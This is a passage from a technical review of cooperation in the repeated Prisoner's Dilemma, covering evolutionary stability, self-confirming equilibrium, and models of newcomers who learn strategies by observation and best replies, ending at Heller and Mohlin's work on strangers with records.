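Weaker definitions of stability help only a little. A strategy is neutrally stable if it does at least as well as any rare newcomer, and the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has infinitely many neutrally stable strategies. A stricter definition also requires that no neutral newcomer can make it possible for a third strategy to invade. García and van Veelen (2016) prove in *In and out of equilibrium I* that no strategy meets it. If residents cooperate fully, a neutral newcomer can leave out the punishment that deters defectors, so defectors can invade. If they do not, a neutral newcomer can reward unexpected cooperation, so a more cooperative strategy can invade.

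García and van Veelen (2018) simulated the evolution of strategies with memory of any length. Each strategy is a finite automaton, a list of internal states that specifies a move for each state and the next state after each move by the opponent. Mutations add or delete a state, or change what a state does. Populations that started from AllD moved back and forth between defection and cooperation. In large populations, nearly all the common strategies were Nash equilibria, meaning that nobody could do better by switching to another strategy. In populations of more than 500, indirect invasions caused over 80 per cent of the transitions between equilibria.

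García and van Veelen conclude that how new strategies arise matters more for cooperation than how sophisticated the strategies are. They left out mutations that combine parts of two existing strategies, because they expected these to change how often each mutant appears but not the overall pattern. Partial imitation combines strategies in this way, although it is far from random.

Selection can act on an unused reply if keeping it lowers a strategy's payoff. Van Veelen and García (2012) found in *In and out of equilibrium II* that when complexity slightly reduces payoffs, AllD is the only ESS with a fixed share below which every newcomer fails. This reduction also favours AllC over Tit-for-Tat among cooperators, so they lose the ability to retaliate through selection as well as by chance.

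### Judging stability in games with small errors

The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a remedy in 1983, which Heller and Mohlin (2015) adopt in *Stable Observable Behavior*. It adds a small probability of error to the game, so that every history sometimes occurs. A strategy passes if it is stable in the resulting game and remains stable as errors become rarer and rarer.

*Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) shows that a strategy that does not randomise is evolutionarily stable if it is the best reply to itself after every possible history, including those that only mistakes can produce. Mistakes make every history possible, so a newcomer that replies differently after any of them will sometimes do so and earn less. AllD and a modified version of Tit-for-Tat meet this condition. The original Tit-for-Tat does not, because forgiving another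 Tit-for-Tat player's mistaken defection earns more than retaliating.

Win-Stay-Lose-Shift meets the condition in a very long game if *c* is below one half, which is also when it resists AllD. Defecting after mutual cooperation earns 1 and then 0, while cooperating earns 1 − *c* in both rounds. The same comparison applies after mutual defection, since the opponent is about to cooperate. After a round when only one player cooperated, the opponent is about to defect, so cooperating would cost *c* and delay the return to mutual cooperation.

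Errors do not produce an ESS in every version of the game. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* shows that when players take turns instead of moving at the same time, memory-one players who make errors can sustain stable cooperation only if they randomise after mutual defection. They will randomise only if both moves earn the same payoff, so a newcomer who favours one of the moves does as well against the residents as they do, and none of these cooperative strategies is an ESS.

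Even very rare errors can also change a game's outcome considerably. Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, calculated how large the benefit of cooperation must be, relative to its cost, for cooperation to prevail among people who play with their neighbours on a network and copy them. They considered deterministic strategies that respond only to the opponent's last move. On a network where a one-shot game requires a benefit-to-cost ratio of 10, endless repetition without errors lowers the requirement to 3.4, but errors at any rate, however low, raise it back to 10.

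### Self-confirming equilibrium

Economists who study learning met the problem of unused replies in a different form. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best reply to what they believe about the others, and those beliefs are exactly right. Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Self-confirming equilibrium*, kept the requirement of a best reply but relaxed the requirement about beliefs. Their definition has two conditions:

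1. Each player's strategy is a best reply to that player's beliefs about the others.
2. Those beliefs are correct in every situation that arises when everyone follows their strategy.

Every Nash equilibrium meets both conditions, because beliefs that are correct everywhere are also correct along the path of play. The reverse does not hold. Suppose Alice and Bob both play AllC, and each believes the other plays Grim. Defecting against Grim would earn 1 once and then nothing, so cooperating is the best reply to these beliefs when *c* is less than δ. Every cooperative round is consistent with the beliefs, so further cooperation will never correct them. But this is not a Nash equilibrium, since either player would earn more by defecting. Kim and colleagues use the term in their own sense, applying it to populations of learners.

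Alice and Bob still end up with an outcome that a Nash equilibrium could produce, because two real Grim players would cooperate too. According to Fudenberg and Levine's survey *Learning and Equilibrium* (2009), this holds in all two-player games, provided everyone in the same role has the same beliefs. This is because replacing each player's unused replies with the ones the other expects makes the beliefs true without changing the path of play.

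This substitution can fail when there are three players, as in a game that Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999) discuss in *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. Player 1 continues or stops. If she continues, player 2 continues or stops. If either stops, player 3 chooses between L and R without knowing who stopped.

| Path of play | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 1 | 1 |
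| One stops and player 3 chooses L | 3 | 0 |
| One stops and player 3 chooses R | 0 | 3 |

Suppose player 1 believes that player 3 would choose R, and player 2 believes that player 3 would choose L. Both continue, so player 3 never moves and neither learns that one of them must be wrong. In a Nash equilibrium, they would have to agree on the probability *r* that player 3 chooses R. Player 1 continues only if 3(1 − *r*) ≤ 1, which requires *r* ≥ 2/3, and player 2 continues only if 3*r* ≤ 1, which requires *r* ≤ 1/3, so they cannot both continue in a Nash equilibrium.

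This depends on player 3 being unable to tell who stopped. If players can always identify who departed from the expected path, and everyone in a role holds the same beliefs, which treat the other players' choices as independent, then every self-confirming equilibrium outcome is also a Nash equilibrium outcome. *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) gives a counterexample to one of Fudenberg and Levine's more general theorems but shows that this result still holds.

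Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, point out that someone who wrongly expects an untried action to succeed will try it and find out, while someone who wrongly expects it to fail will avoid it and never see evidence to the contrary. The pessimistic belief therefore lasts longer.

Fewer wrong beliefs can survive when players observe more. Formenti (2026) proves in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* that better feedback shrinks the set of self-confirming outcomes, even when players suspect that all their models of one another are flawed. But for players this cautious, a Nash equilibrium in which players randomise need not be self-confirming.

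### How people acquire replies they have not seen

In these games, a wrong belief about how another player would reply remains wrong, but an imitator who acts on such a belief can add the imagined strategy to the population. If Carol wrongly assumes that Alice would forgive a defection and adopts what she takes to be Alice's strategy, the population has one more player who forgives.

Self-confirming beliefs are connected to evolutionary stability through the replies that go unused once a population's behaviour has settled down. These replies do not affect payoffs, so selection does not act on them, but they determine what a rare newcomer can earn. Whether the newcomer can invade therefore depends on how the residents acquired those replies. Two populations with the same payoffs and visible behaviour may differ in stability because their members learn differently.

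The cooperative population again consists of Tit-for-Tat and AllC players, and each strategy starts with half of it. With *c* at 0.2 and δ at 0.9, AllD can invade when AllC exceeds 78 per cent of the population. The table compares four ways players can acquire their reply to a defection, in a finite population without mutation.

| How people acquire the reply | Share of AllC players | Can AllD invade? |
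|---|---|---|
| Inherit or copy the whole strategy | Drifts at random | At some point, with a probability of about 64% |
| Keep their own reply if they have seen no other | Stays at 50% | No |
| Assume that cooperators always forgive | 100% after one generation | Yes |
| Assume that cooperators retaliate | 0% after one generation | No |

Under inheritance, drift is equally likely to raise or lower the share of AllC, so the chance that the share reaches 78 per cent before it reaches zero is 0.5/0.78. Partial imitators do not drift, because they learn nothing new from seeing cooperation. Partial imitation can make Tit-for-Tat hard to learn, but here it also protects Tit-for-Tat from gradual replacement by AllC.

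The last two rows describe newcomers who have no habits and rely on a prior belief, which overrides whatever the previous generation would have done. If everyone assumes forgiveness, the population becomes defenceless within a generation, without any observable change in behaviour.

Players can have reasons for their prior beliefs. Dekel and colleagues consider players who know each other's payoffs and expect each other to act accordingly. In their three-player game, if player 3 earns more from R no matter who stopped, the other two should both expect R. Player 2 will then stop, so the self-confirming outcome no longer occurs.

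A player may also know who has had the chance to learn. *Rationalizable partition-confirmed equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Kamada, 2015) gives an example in which player 1 can stay out and earn 0, or join. Joining earns her 1.1 if player 2 beats player 3 at matching pennies, a zero-sum game, and −0.9 if player 2 loses. If the other two play only when she joins, they may not have learned to play evenly, and she may stay out for fear that player 2 would lose. If they play each other whether or not she joins, she can infer that they have learned to play evenly, so joining is worth 0.1 on average.

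Carol would not learn much about Alice from this kind of reasoning, because either retaliation or forgiveness may be Alice's best reply to a defection, depending on what she expects the defector to do next.

### When errors and experiments are enough

One reply to this argument is that real people make mistakes and try things out, which exposes the missing replies and makes the standard analysis correct again. Suppose a learner sees a reply to a defection with probability *s* and copies it, and otherwise assumes forgiveness with probability *h*. If a new generation replaces the old one and payoffs play no part, the share of people who forgive changes from *y* to

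$$y' = s\,y + (1 - s)\,h$$

The gap between *y* and *h* shrinks by a factor of *s* in each generation, so the learners' assumption eventually prevails unless *s* is exactly 1 or selection acts against that assumption.

With δ at 0.9, games last ten rounds on average. If players slip once in a thousand moves, at most about 2 per cent of games contain a slip, and a learner who watches ten games has less than a one in five chance of seeing one. Selection is weak because people who forgive and people who retaliate earn different payoffs only in games with a slip. As errors become rarer, selection weakens in proportion, but the effect of the learners' assumption stays the same. Selten's test therefore suits genetic inheritance, where only chance opposes even very weak selection on a reply. If learners guess, a strategy that passes the test may still disappear.

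If players slip once in ten moves, a ten-round game contains two slips on average. Almost everyone who watches ten games then sees how people respond to a defection, so *s* is close to 1 and selection can easily outweigh the remaining guesses. The standard results are then a good approximation. The error rates that Anwar and Georgalos estimated for people would be high enough for this, if they reflect real slips.

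Deliberate experiments have similar strengths and limits. Fudenberg and Levine's survey reports that non-Nash outcomes cannot last if players keep trying every available action along the path of play, and that very patient players will experiment enough to ensure this. Learning what would happen further from the path is harder. *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games* (2017) cites a result that even patient, rational players may not experiment enough to reach the backward induction outcome, in which everyone chooses optimally at every point of the game, including points that play never reaches.

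The survey explains why with an example in which everyone experiments with probability 1/*t* in period *t*. Players on the path of play never stop experimenting, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. A player who gets to move only when someone else experiments will herself experiment with probability 1/*t*². These probabilities add up to about 1.6, so she tries her alternatives only a few times, however long play continues.

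Occasional deviations can even mislead. In an invented example from Fudenberg and Levine's paper on the Lucas critique, two countries attract a foreign investor by granting it a monopoly. Each unit of investment then brings a total gain of 3 to the country and the investor. In 10 per cent of periods, one country refuses to grant the monopoly, and the investor moves everything to the other. Officials who study the record find that a country gains nothing when it refuses and 3.3 on average when it does not. If both refused at once, the investor would invest in both, and each country would gain 4 in total, but this never happens. Similarly, Carol can learn from single slips how Alice answers one defection, but not how Alice would treat a persistent defector.

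When the first defectors invade, everyone can see replies that had gone unused. In a model by Nöldeke and Samuelson that the survey describes, one individual's chance deviation can eventually change a whole population's beliefs. Each period, some people observe every game and correct their beliefs about the situations that arose, while keeping their old beliefs about the rest. This is partial imitation applied to beliefs. But the replies people already have determine whether defection succeeds at first. If most players are AllC and defectors are prospering, some learners will see that Tit-for-Tat players lose less to defectors and may copy the retaliation, but others will copy the defectors.

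## Learners who infer the common strategy and choose the best reply

Carol could infer which strategies would explain what Alice and Bob do and choose whatever earns the most against those strategies, instead of copying the replies she has seen. Kim and colleagues model such learners in a population where everyone uses the same memory-one strategy. Each newcomer watches some pairs play, infers what the common strategy might be and adopts the reply with the highest expected payoff. When cooperating lowers a player's payoff only slightly, newcomers who see too little to identify the strategy can move a population away from defection, while newcomers who identify it correctly keep defecting.

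### Best replies to a known strategy

Suppose first that newcomers know the common strategy exactly. They compare the average payoffs of all sixteen memory-one strategies against it in a very long game with rare errors. The table gives the best reply to each strategy and that reply's average payoff per round as the error rate ε approaches zero.

| Common strategy | Best reply | Payoff of the best reply |
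|---|---|---|
| AllD | AllD | 0 |
| Grim | AllC if *c* < 1/3, Grim if *c* > 1/3 | 1/3 − *c*, or 0 |
| Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | Itself if *c* < 1/2, AllD if *c* > 1/2 | 1 − *c*, or 1/2 |
| [0, 1, 1, 0] | Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | 1 |
| [1, 1, 1, 0] | [0, 0, 0, 1] | 1 |
| Tit-for-Tat | AllC | 1 − *c* |
| AllC, [0, 1, 0, 1], [0, 1, 1, 1], [1, 1, 0, 1] | AllD | 1 |
| [0, 0, 0, 1], [0, 0, 1, 1], [1, 1, 0, 0] | AllD | 1/2 |
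| [0, 1, 0, 0] | AllD | 1/3 |
| [0, 0, 1, 0] | [1, 0, 1, 1] | (1 − *c*)/2 |
| [1, 0, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 0, 1] if *c* < 1/2, AllD if *c* > 1/2 | 1 − *c*, or 1/2 |

Only AllD, Grim and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift can be best replies to themselves, so only these three can be Nash equilibria in which everyone plays the same strategy. AllD is a best reply to itself for any cost *c*, and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift is one when *c* is below one half.

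Grim's threshold of one third comes from AllC's payoff against it. While both cooperate, a mistake by either player makes the Grim player start defecting, so cooperation ends at a rate of 2ε per round. The AllC player keeps cooperating, so mutual cooperation resumes once the Grim player cooperates by mistake, which happens at a rate of ε. The pair therefore spends one third of its rounds in mutual cooperation. The AllC player loses *c* in every round and earns 1/3 − *c*, which is more than the near-zero payoff of two Grim players when *c* is below one third.

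*Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* finds the same three strategies with a different model. Two players take turns learning the best memory-one reply to each other. They make no errors, and a payoff in the next round counts δ times as much as one now. Written for the donation game, the paper's equilibrium conditions are δ > *c*/(1 − *c*) for Win-Stay-Lose-Shift and δ > *c* for Grim. As δ approaches 1, the Win-Stay-Lose-Shift condition again becomes *c* < 1/2, but Grim is an equilibrium at every cost. Grim does worse in the model of Kim and colleagues because errors keep breaking up cooperation between Grim players, and a more forgiving player can sometimes restore it.

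If each generation adopts the best reply to the previous generation's strategy, AllC replaces Tit-for-Tat, and AllD then replaces AllC. When *c* is below one third, fourteen of the sixteen strategies eventually lead to AllD, where the population stays. The other two, Win-Stay-Lose-Shift and [0, 1, 1, 0], lead to Win-Stay-Lose-Shift.

Leaving out strategies that randomise probably has little effect on which replies learners choose. Kim and colleagues argue that almost every common strategy, including those that randomise, has a single best reply, which does not randomise. They prove this for strategies that respond only to the other player's last move, cooperating with probability *p* after cooperation and *q* after defection. Each cooperative move lowers the player's payoff by *c* and raises the chance that the partner cooperates next by *p* − *q*. So among replies of the same type, AllC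 is best when *p* − *q* is greater than *c*, and AllD is best when it is smaller.

### Learning from a defecting population

In the version with uncertainty, the newcomer does not play while she is learning. Kim and colleagues compare this to how children pick up social norms. She watches many pairs, but their number *M* is far below 1/ε, so she almost never sees what follows an error. Her observations are still enough to find the best reply to ten of the sixteen strategies. The other six fall into two groups of three that look the same to her. Strategies in one group nearly always defect, and those in the other nearly always cooperate.

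A newcomer who sees almost nothing but defection has three candidates: AllD, [0, 1, 1, 0] and Grim. She gives each a probability of one third. Her observations hardly change these probabilities, as Kim and colleagues confirmed by calculating the case where *M* is about 1/√ε, for error rates between one in a hundred and one in a million. At those two extremes she would watch 10 pairs and 1,000 pairs. She then averages each possible reply's payoff over the three candidates:

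| Reply | Against AllD | Against [0, 1, 1, 0] | Against Grim | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | −*c*/2 | 1 | (1 − 3*c*)/5 | (12 − 11*c*)/30 |
| Grim | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/9 |
| AllD | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 |

Each payoff is calculated in the same way as the one-third figure above. When errors are rare, a pair repeats one pattern of play until someone makes an error, and the share of time it spends in each pattern depends on how quickly errors move the pair out of it.

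When a Win-Stay-Lose-Shift player meets a Grim player, a mistake by either ends mutual cooperation, which happens at rate 2ε. The Grim player then defects continually, and the Win-Stay-Lose-Shift player alternates between D and C. Mutual cooperation returns only when the Grim player cooperates by mistake in a round when the other player is cooperating. The other player cooperates every other round, so this happens at rate ε/2. Both players therefore cooperate in one fifth of rounds. The Win-Stay-Lose-Shift player cooperates alone in two fifths, and both defect in the remaining two fifths. The Win-Stay-Lose-Shift player's payoff is (1 − *c*)/5 − 2*c*/5, or (1 − 3*c*)/5.

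Against [0, 1, 1, 0], a Win-Stay-Lose-Shift player soon reaches a pattern in which she defects and her partner cooperates. She has won, so she keeps defecting, and her partner cooperates again after being exploited because the strategy's second digit is 1. If either player slips, they return to this pattern within a few rounds, so she earns 1. A Grim player can also exploit [0, 1, 1, 0], but the pair can get stuck in mutual defection. Slips move them into mutual defection at a rate of ε and out of it at a rate of 2ε, so the Grim player exploits the partner two thirds of the time.

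Win-Stay-Lose-Shift has the higher average when

$$\frac{12 - 11c}{30} > \frac{2}{9}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad c < \frac{16}{33} \approx 0.485$$

Above that cost, Grim is best. No other strategy does better at any cost. AllD never looks best because it earns no more than Grim against any of the three candidates and less against [0, 1, 1, 0].

### Learning from a cooperating population

A newcomer who sees almost only cooperation assigns equal probability to Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, [1, 1, 1, 0] and AllC. The two leading replies are Win-Stay-Lose-Shift and [0, 0, 0, 1], which cooperates only after mutual defection.

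| Reply | Against Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | Against [1, 1, 1, 0] | Against AllC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | 1 − *c* | 1 − *c*/3 | 1 − *c*/2 | 1 − 11*c*/18 |
| [0, 0, 0, 1] | (2 − *c*)/3 | 1 | 1 | (8 − *c*)/9 |
| AllD | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 | 13/18 |

Against AllC, a Win-Stay-Lose-Shift player alternates between long periods of mutual cooperation and long periods of exploitation. If she defects by mistake, she earns 1, which counts as a win, so she keeps defecting. A mistake by either player switches the pair between the two patterns, so each pattern takes up half the rounds and she earns (1 − *c*)/2 + 1/2 on average. Against [1, 1, 1, 0], mutual cooperation ends at a rate of 2ε, but exploitation ends at a rate of ε because only her own mistake ends it. She therefore exploits the partner in two thirds of rounds and earns 1 − *c*/3 on average.

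A player of [0, 0, 0, 1] exploits AllC and [1, 1, 1, 0] in nearly every round. If a slip leads to mutual defection, she cooperates once, which makes the [1, 1, 1, 0] player cooperate again. AllD never cooperates, so it stays stuck in mutual defection. Against Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, [0, 0, 0, 1] produces a three-round cycle in which both cooperate, then she defects alone, then both defect. Her payoffs in these rounds are 1 − *c*, 1 and 0.

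Win-Stay-Lose-Shift has the higher average when

$$1 - \frac{11c}{18} > \frac{8 - c}{9}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad c < \frac{2}{9} \approx 0.222$$

### Where the population ends up

These results replace six rows of the best-reply table, and the remaining rows still apply. The strategies that newcomers adopt again after watching them are:

| Cost of cooperation | Newcomers know the strategy | Newcomers see too few moves |
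|---|---|---|
| Below 2/9 | AllD, Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | Win-Stay-Lose-Shift |
| 2/9 to 1/3 | AllD, Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | None |
| 1/3 to 16/33 | AllD, Grim, Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | None |
| 16/33 to 1/2 | AllD, Grim, Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | Grim |
| Above 1/2 | AllD, Grim | Grim |

When *c* is below 2/9, every starting point leads to Win-Stay-Lose-Shift. The longest route starts at [0, 0, 1, 0] and passes through [1, 0, 1, 1], [1, 1, 0, 1] and AllD.

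The population escapes defection below 16/33, but cooperation lasts only below 2/9. Between these thresholds, newcomers abandon AllD for Win-Stay-Lose-Shift. The next generation sees constant cooperation, suspects that it can exploit the residents and adopts [0, 0, 0, 1]. Players of that strategy alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Newcomers recognise this, and their best reply is AllD, so the cycle repeats. The population cooperates almost always in one generation, half the time in the next and hardly ever in the one after.

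Above 16/33, every starting point leads to Grim. A population that moves from AllD to Grim still defects nearly all the time.

Kim and colleagues call a strategy self-confirming if newcomers who watch it end up choosing it. If it is also a Nash equilibrium, they call it a SCENE, from the abbreviations SCE (self-confirming equilibrium) and NE. They argue that a culture needs both properties to last. If the common strategy isn't a Nash equilibrium, someone who happens to do something else earns more and keeps doing it. If it isn't self-confirming, someone who begins to doubt the common belief may not find the evidence to dispel the doubt. The paper emphasises Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, which is a SCENE when *c* is below 2/9. Grim is also a SCENE when *c* is above 16/33, so a SCENE need not be cooperative.

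### Why uncertainty affects defection and cooperation differently

Kim and colleagues argue that defection is hard to learn by watching defectors because nobody cooperates, so an observer can't tell how the residents would react to cooperation. Win-Stay-Lose-Shift is hard to learn too, but they argue that the uncertainty is asymmetric because mutual cooperation gives a higher payoff than mutual defection.

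This explains why the population gains from the change, but it is only a small part of the newcomer's own calculation. Suppose *c* is 0.2. A newcomer among defectors expects Win-Stay-Lose-Shift to earn −0.1 if the residents play AllD, 0.08 if they play Grim and 1 if they play [0, 1, 1, 0], because the newcomer would then be defecting against someone who keeps cooperating. Newcomers therefore choose Win-Stay-Lose-Shift almost entirely because they hope to exploit the residents. When a whole generation chooses it, its members meet each other instead, cooperate and earn 0.8.

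Uncertainty about the common strategy can help or hurt cooperation, depending on what that strategy is. If newcomers know that everyone plays AllC, they defect. If they can't rule out Win-Stay-Lose-Shift and the cost *c* is below 2/9, they choose Win-Stay-Lose-Shift and keep cooperating, because open exploitation might provoke retaliation. Win-Stay-Lose-Shift is also a good hedge, since it still exploits AllC half the time. But a population that already plays Win-Stay-Lose-Shift is safer when newcomers know it, because they then keep the strategy whenever *c* is below one half, rather than only below 2/9.

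More observation can therefore reduce cooperation. If *c* is 0.1 and ε is 0.01, newcomers who watch ten pairs of defectors adopt Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, while those who watch many thousands of pairs identify AllD and defect.

### How much depends on the prior

Equal probabilities are not neutral, because they depend on which strategies the newcomer lists. [0, 1, 1, 0] is an odd rule that cooperates after exactly one player has cooperated and defects otherwise. The paper that studied reinforcement learning calls it anti-Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, because each of its digits is the opposite of the corresponding digit in Win-Stay-Lose-Shift. Of the three strategies that look the same in a defecting population, it is the only one to which Win-Stay-Lose-Shift is the best reply.

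Kim and colleagues examined other priors, and published calculations for both groups of look-alikes at nine costs from 0.1 to 0.9. Let *f*₀, *f*₆ and *f*₈ be the probabilities a newcomer gives to AllD, [0, 1, 1, 0] and Grim. They report that Win-Stay-Lose-Shift looks best among defectors when two inequalities hold:

$$f_6 > \frac{f_8}{3} - \frac{5c}{4 + 3c} \qquad\text{and}\qquad f_6 > \frac{3c}{2 + 3c} - \frac{3}{5}\cdot\frac{2 - c}{2 + 3c}\,f_8$$

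The left inequality compares Win-Stay-Lose-Shift with [1, 1, 0, 1], which cooperates more, and the right one compares it with Grim.

If the probability of [0, 1, 1, 0] is almost zero and the rest is split equally between AllD and Grim, the left-hand inequality requires *c* to be above 4/27 (about 0.148), and the right-hand one requires *c* to be below 2/11 (about 0.182). Win-Stay-Lose-Shift looks best only in this narrow band. Checking all sixteen replies narrows the band further, because [1, 1, 1, 0] earns slightly more than Win-Stay-Lose-Shift until *c* reaches 3/19 (about 0.158). Above the band, newcomers choose Grim and keep defecting. At the lowest costs they choose [1, 1, 0, 1], and defection returns because the next generation can recognise and exploit that strategy.

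A small suspicion is enough to restore the original result when cooperation is cheap. With the remaining probability again split equally between AllD and Grim, the inequalities give the following minimum for [0, 1, 1, 0]:

| Cost of cooperation | Probability of [0, 1, 1, 0] above which Win-Stay-Lose-Shift looks best |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% |
| 0.2 | 3% |
| 0.3 | 16% |
| 0.4 | 26% |
| 0.9 | 54% |

So at a cost of 0.2, a newcomer needs to believe only that there is about a one in thirty chance that the residents play [0, 1, 1, 0]. But she may have no reason to believe even that. If the residents once chose their strategy the way she is choosing hers, it should be the best reply to something. AllD and Grim are both among the best replies to the sixteen strategies, but [0, 1, 1, 0] is not. A newcomer who knows the payoffs and assumes that the residents optimise therefore has grounds to rule out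 [0, 1, 1, 0], the strategy on which the escape from defection mostly depends.

The same reasoning removes [1, 1, 1, 0] from the cooperative group, since it isn't the best reply to any of the sixteen either. This makes cooperation safer. For that group Kim and colleagues give the condition

$$f_9 > \frac{c}{1 - c}\left(1 + \frac{f_{15}}{2}\right)$$

where *f*₉ and *f*₁₅ are the probabilities of Win-Stay-Lose-Shift and AllC. With one half on each, newcomers keep Win-Stay-Lose-Shift when *c* is below 2/7, instead of 2/9. If newcomers discard both odd strategies, then between 2/11 and 2/7 a Grim population goes on defecting and a Win-Stay-Lose-Shift population goes on cooperating. Uncertainty no longer moves populations from one to the other.

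### Whether defection is self-confirming

Kim and colleagues conclude that AllD cannot be self-confirming when observation leaves newcomers uncertain. AllD can be self-confirming under Fudenberg and Levine's original definition, because players in an AllD population who believe that everyone always defects are right, and defecting is the best reply to that belief.

The two definitions differ in which beliefs they allow. Under the original definition, a strategy is self-confirming if some suitable belief supports it, and Dekel and colleagues stress that beliefs about what never happens may be "completely arbitrary". In the model of Kim and colleagues, the equal prior fixes the belief, and the common strategy must be the best reply to that belief. Their result means that a population of defectors won't last if newcomers arrive with this prior, but it does not rule out defection among people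 who expect defectors to keep defecting.

The difference also explains why the researchers need a combined notion. Under the original definition, every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming, so requiring both properties would be the same as requiring a Nash equilibrium. Requiring both is stricter here only because the prior can prevent a Nash equilibrium such as AllD from being self-confirming.

Restricting priors is a legitimate way to narrow down equilibria. In their paper on the Lucas critique, Fudenberg and Levine discuss beliefs that follow from knowing others' payoffs. But they also say that learning theory applies only if players' priors are weak enough for evidence to change them. Newcomers in the model of Kim and colleagues would revise their beliefs if they saw enough errors, but they stop watching and commit to a strategy before enough errors occur.

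### Optimising newcomers and uniform populations

The newcomers don't have to see anyone's payoff, a requirement that *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* identifies as one of the difficulties of learning by imitation. But they must know the payoffs of the game, list every possible strategy, work out how often each situation would arise under each one, and find the best of sixteen replies. Kim and colleagues describe this as "less bounded" rationality. They acknowledge that switching straight to the best reply predicts human learning poorly because it leaves no room for chance, although modified versions fit experiments reasonably well. To support the inference step, they cite evidence that mammals, birds, a fish and an insect update their estimates roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes when they forage or choose mates.

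Because they optimise, the newcomers in the model adopt Win-Stay-Lose-Shift in a population of AllD players, although nobody around them uses it. An imitator who copies successful people would have nobody better to copy, since everyone earns the same. An imitator who guessed one of the three look-alikes at random would do no better than the residents. One who guessed AllD or Grim would go on defecting, and one who guessed [0, 1, 1, 0] would cooperate in about half of all rounds with residents who never cooperate.

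Their timing matters as well. Suppose that only a share *x* of the population has switched from AllD to Win-Stay-Lose-Shift. Those who switched earn 1 − *c* from each other and −*c*/2 from defectors, while defectors earn one half from those who switched and nothing from each other. The people who switched do better when

$$x(1 - c) - (1 - x)\frac{c}{2} > \frac{x}{2}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad x > \frac{c}{1 - c}$$

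At a cost of 0.1 this is one ninth of the population, and at 0.2 it is a quarter. If fewer people switch at once, switching lowers their payoffs, and anyone who compared payoffs would go back to defecting. The model avoids this problem by assuming that everyone uses the same strategy at any one time. The assumption also makes inference easier. In a mixed population, a newcomer would see some pairs cooperating, some defecting and some in which one player alternates while the other defects, a mix that none of the sixteen strategies produces by itself.

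Another difficulty is that newcomers don't learn from their own games. The payoffs in the tables are averages over games much longer than 1/ε rounds, since shares such as one fifth and two thirds appear only after many slips, but the newcomers watch far fewer than 1/ε pairs and never reconsider. Someone who plays Win-Stay-Lose-Shift against an AllD player cooperates every other round and gets nothing back. A [0, 1, 1, 0] player would answer her first lone cooperation with cooperation, so within a few rounds she would have strong evidence that the residents don't play [0, 1, 1, 0]. Grim would be harder to rule out, since a Grim player who has started defecting also doesn't return her cooperation.

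### Later work

Two later papers cite the model without extending it. Murase and Baek use it to support their assumption that new strategies appear fairly often, which is when their friendly rivals do best. They suggest that learning by observation may have this effect, because people who misread a strategy adopt something new. Their simulations are also relevant to the restriction to sixteen strategies. With a benefit six times the cost and only eight players, populations limited to memory-one strategies cooperated almost all the time, mostly through Win-Stay-Lose-Shift. When players could use strategies based on up to three previous rounds, cooperation fell to about 80 per cent. They found that Win-Stay-Lose-Shift was easier to replace once the longer-memory strategies were available, and attribute its success in the smaller set to the lack of any strategy that could threaten it.

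In *Inferring to C or not to C* (Patra, Sengupta and colleagues, 2023), players keep learning during the game. The Bayesian player faces a partner who cooperates with probability *p* after her cooperation and *q* after her defection. She starts with equal weights on 121 combinations of *p* and *q*, updates them after each of the partner's moves, and then uses the most probable combination as her own strategy instead of looking for the best reply to it. In other versions she cooperates somewhat less or more than she thinks the partner would.

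Patra and colleagues compared each version with partners drawn from the whole range of *p* and *q*, in games of up to 700 rounds. Defectors could invade the matching player when cooperation brought little benefit and future rounds counted for little. When the benefit was ten times the cost, the matching player resisted defectors even if future rounds counted for less. The less cooperative version held its own against more kinds of partner, and the more generous one did better when the benefit was high.

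In games between just two players, the matching player earned more than her partner when *p* + *q* was above 1, whatever the benefit. Patra and colleagues explain this by treating her as cooperating half the time, which is her average over the range of partners. She then loses *c* in half the rounds and receives help in a share (*p* + *q*)/2 of them, while the partner receives help in half the rounds and loses *c* in a share (*p* + *q*)/2. She earns more than the partner if the partner helps more than half the time.

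Matching has a weakness that the best-reply model does not. If two Bayesian players both happen to open with D, each infers that the other's most likely strategy is never to cooperate, and copies it. Because players in the model make no errors, both then defect for the rest of the game, and every round is consistent with their beliefs.

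## Judging a partner from its past moves

So far, Carol has watched Alice to choose her own strategy. She may also watch Alice because they are about to play each other. To copy a strategy, Carol needs a move for every situation, including those she has never seen. To respond to Alice, she only needs to predict Alice's next move and estimate how her own move will affect her later payoffs. A short record of Alice's past moves can be enough to do this, even when many strategies are consistent with it.

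### Strangers with a record

Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, studied a very large population in which strangers meet at random and play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Before playing, each player sees *k* moves drawn at random from the partner's past games with other people. A player's strategy depends only on how many of those moves were defections. Players care about their long-run average payoff, and defecting today can affect that average because future partners may see the defection.

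Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 1 + *g* and the cooperator gets −*l*. Defecting instead of cooperating therefore gains a player *g* against a cooperator and *l* against a defector. Heller and Mohlin call the game offensive if *g* is larger and defensive if *l* is larger. Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 make the game offensive, since defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. In the donation game, defecting gains *c* against either opponent, so *g* and *l* are equal.

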